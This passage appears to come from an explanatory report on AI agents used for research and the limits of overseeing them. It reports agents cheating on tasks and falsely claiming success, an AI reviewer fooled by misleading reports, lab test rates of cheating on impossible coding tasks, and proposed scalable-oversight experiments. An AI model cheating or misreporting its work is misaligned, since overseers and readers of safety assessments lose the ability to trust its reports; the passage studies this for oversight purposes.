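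A second AI acting as a reviewer helped, but misleading reports sometimes fooled the reviewer too. Its ratings could be surprisingly poor measures of real progress, partly because the agents that cheated accomplished less but looked more successful. This is a problem for the plan to try many ideas and keep the best. Suppose one attempt in five involves cheating, and the reviewer always prefers those attempts. With ten independent attempts, there is an 89% chance that the reviewer will choose one that involves cheating.

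These are mostly one person's experiences with models that have since been replaced, on tasks that were harder and less closely supervised than usual. The companies' own tests have found related behaviour. Bowkis and colleagues cite results on impossible coding tasks, where Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The testers could recognise false claims of success because they knew the tasks had no real solution, but a person reading a safety assessment has no such knowledge to check it against.

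Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the behaviour he saw would become much less of a problem within a year. But he thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on the tasks that are hardest to check, where experts often disagree and checking may be little easier than doing the work. Judging the relevance of an experiment on a flawed model and combining ten studies both seem to be tasks of this kind.

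It is unclear how much scalable oversight would help in practice. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using methods such as debate in production. In one experiment proposed by Bowkis and colleagues, an agent hides errors in a collection of research papers and a second team tries to find them with AI assistance. Other experiments they propose would use research questions that scientists answered after the agents' training data ended. Reviewers could estimate the answers from earlier papers, and the researchers could check whether conclusions the reviewers called 90% likely were right about 90% of the time.
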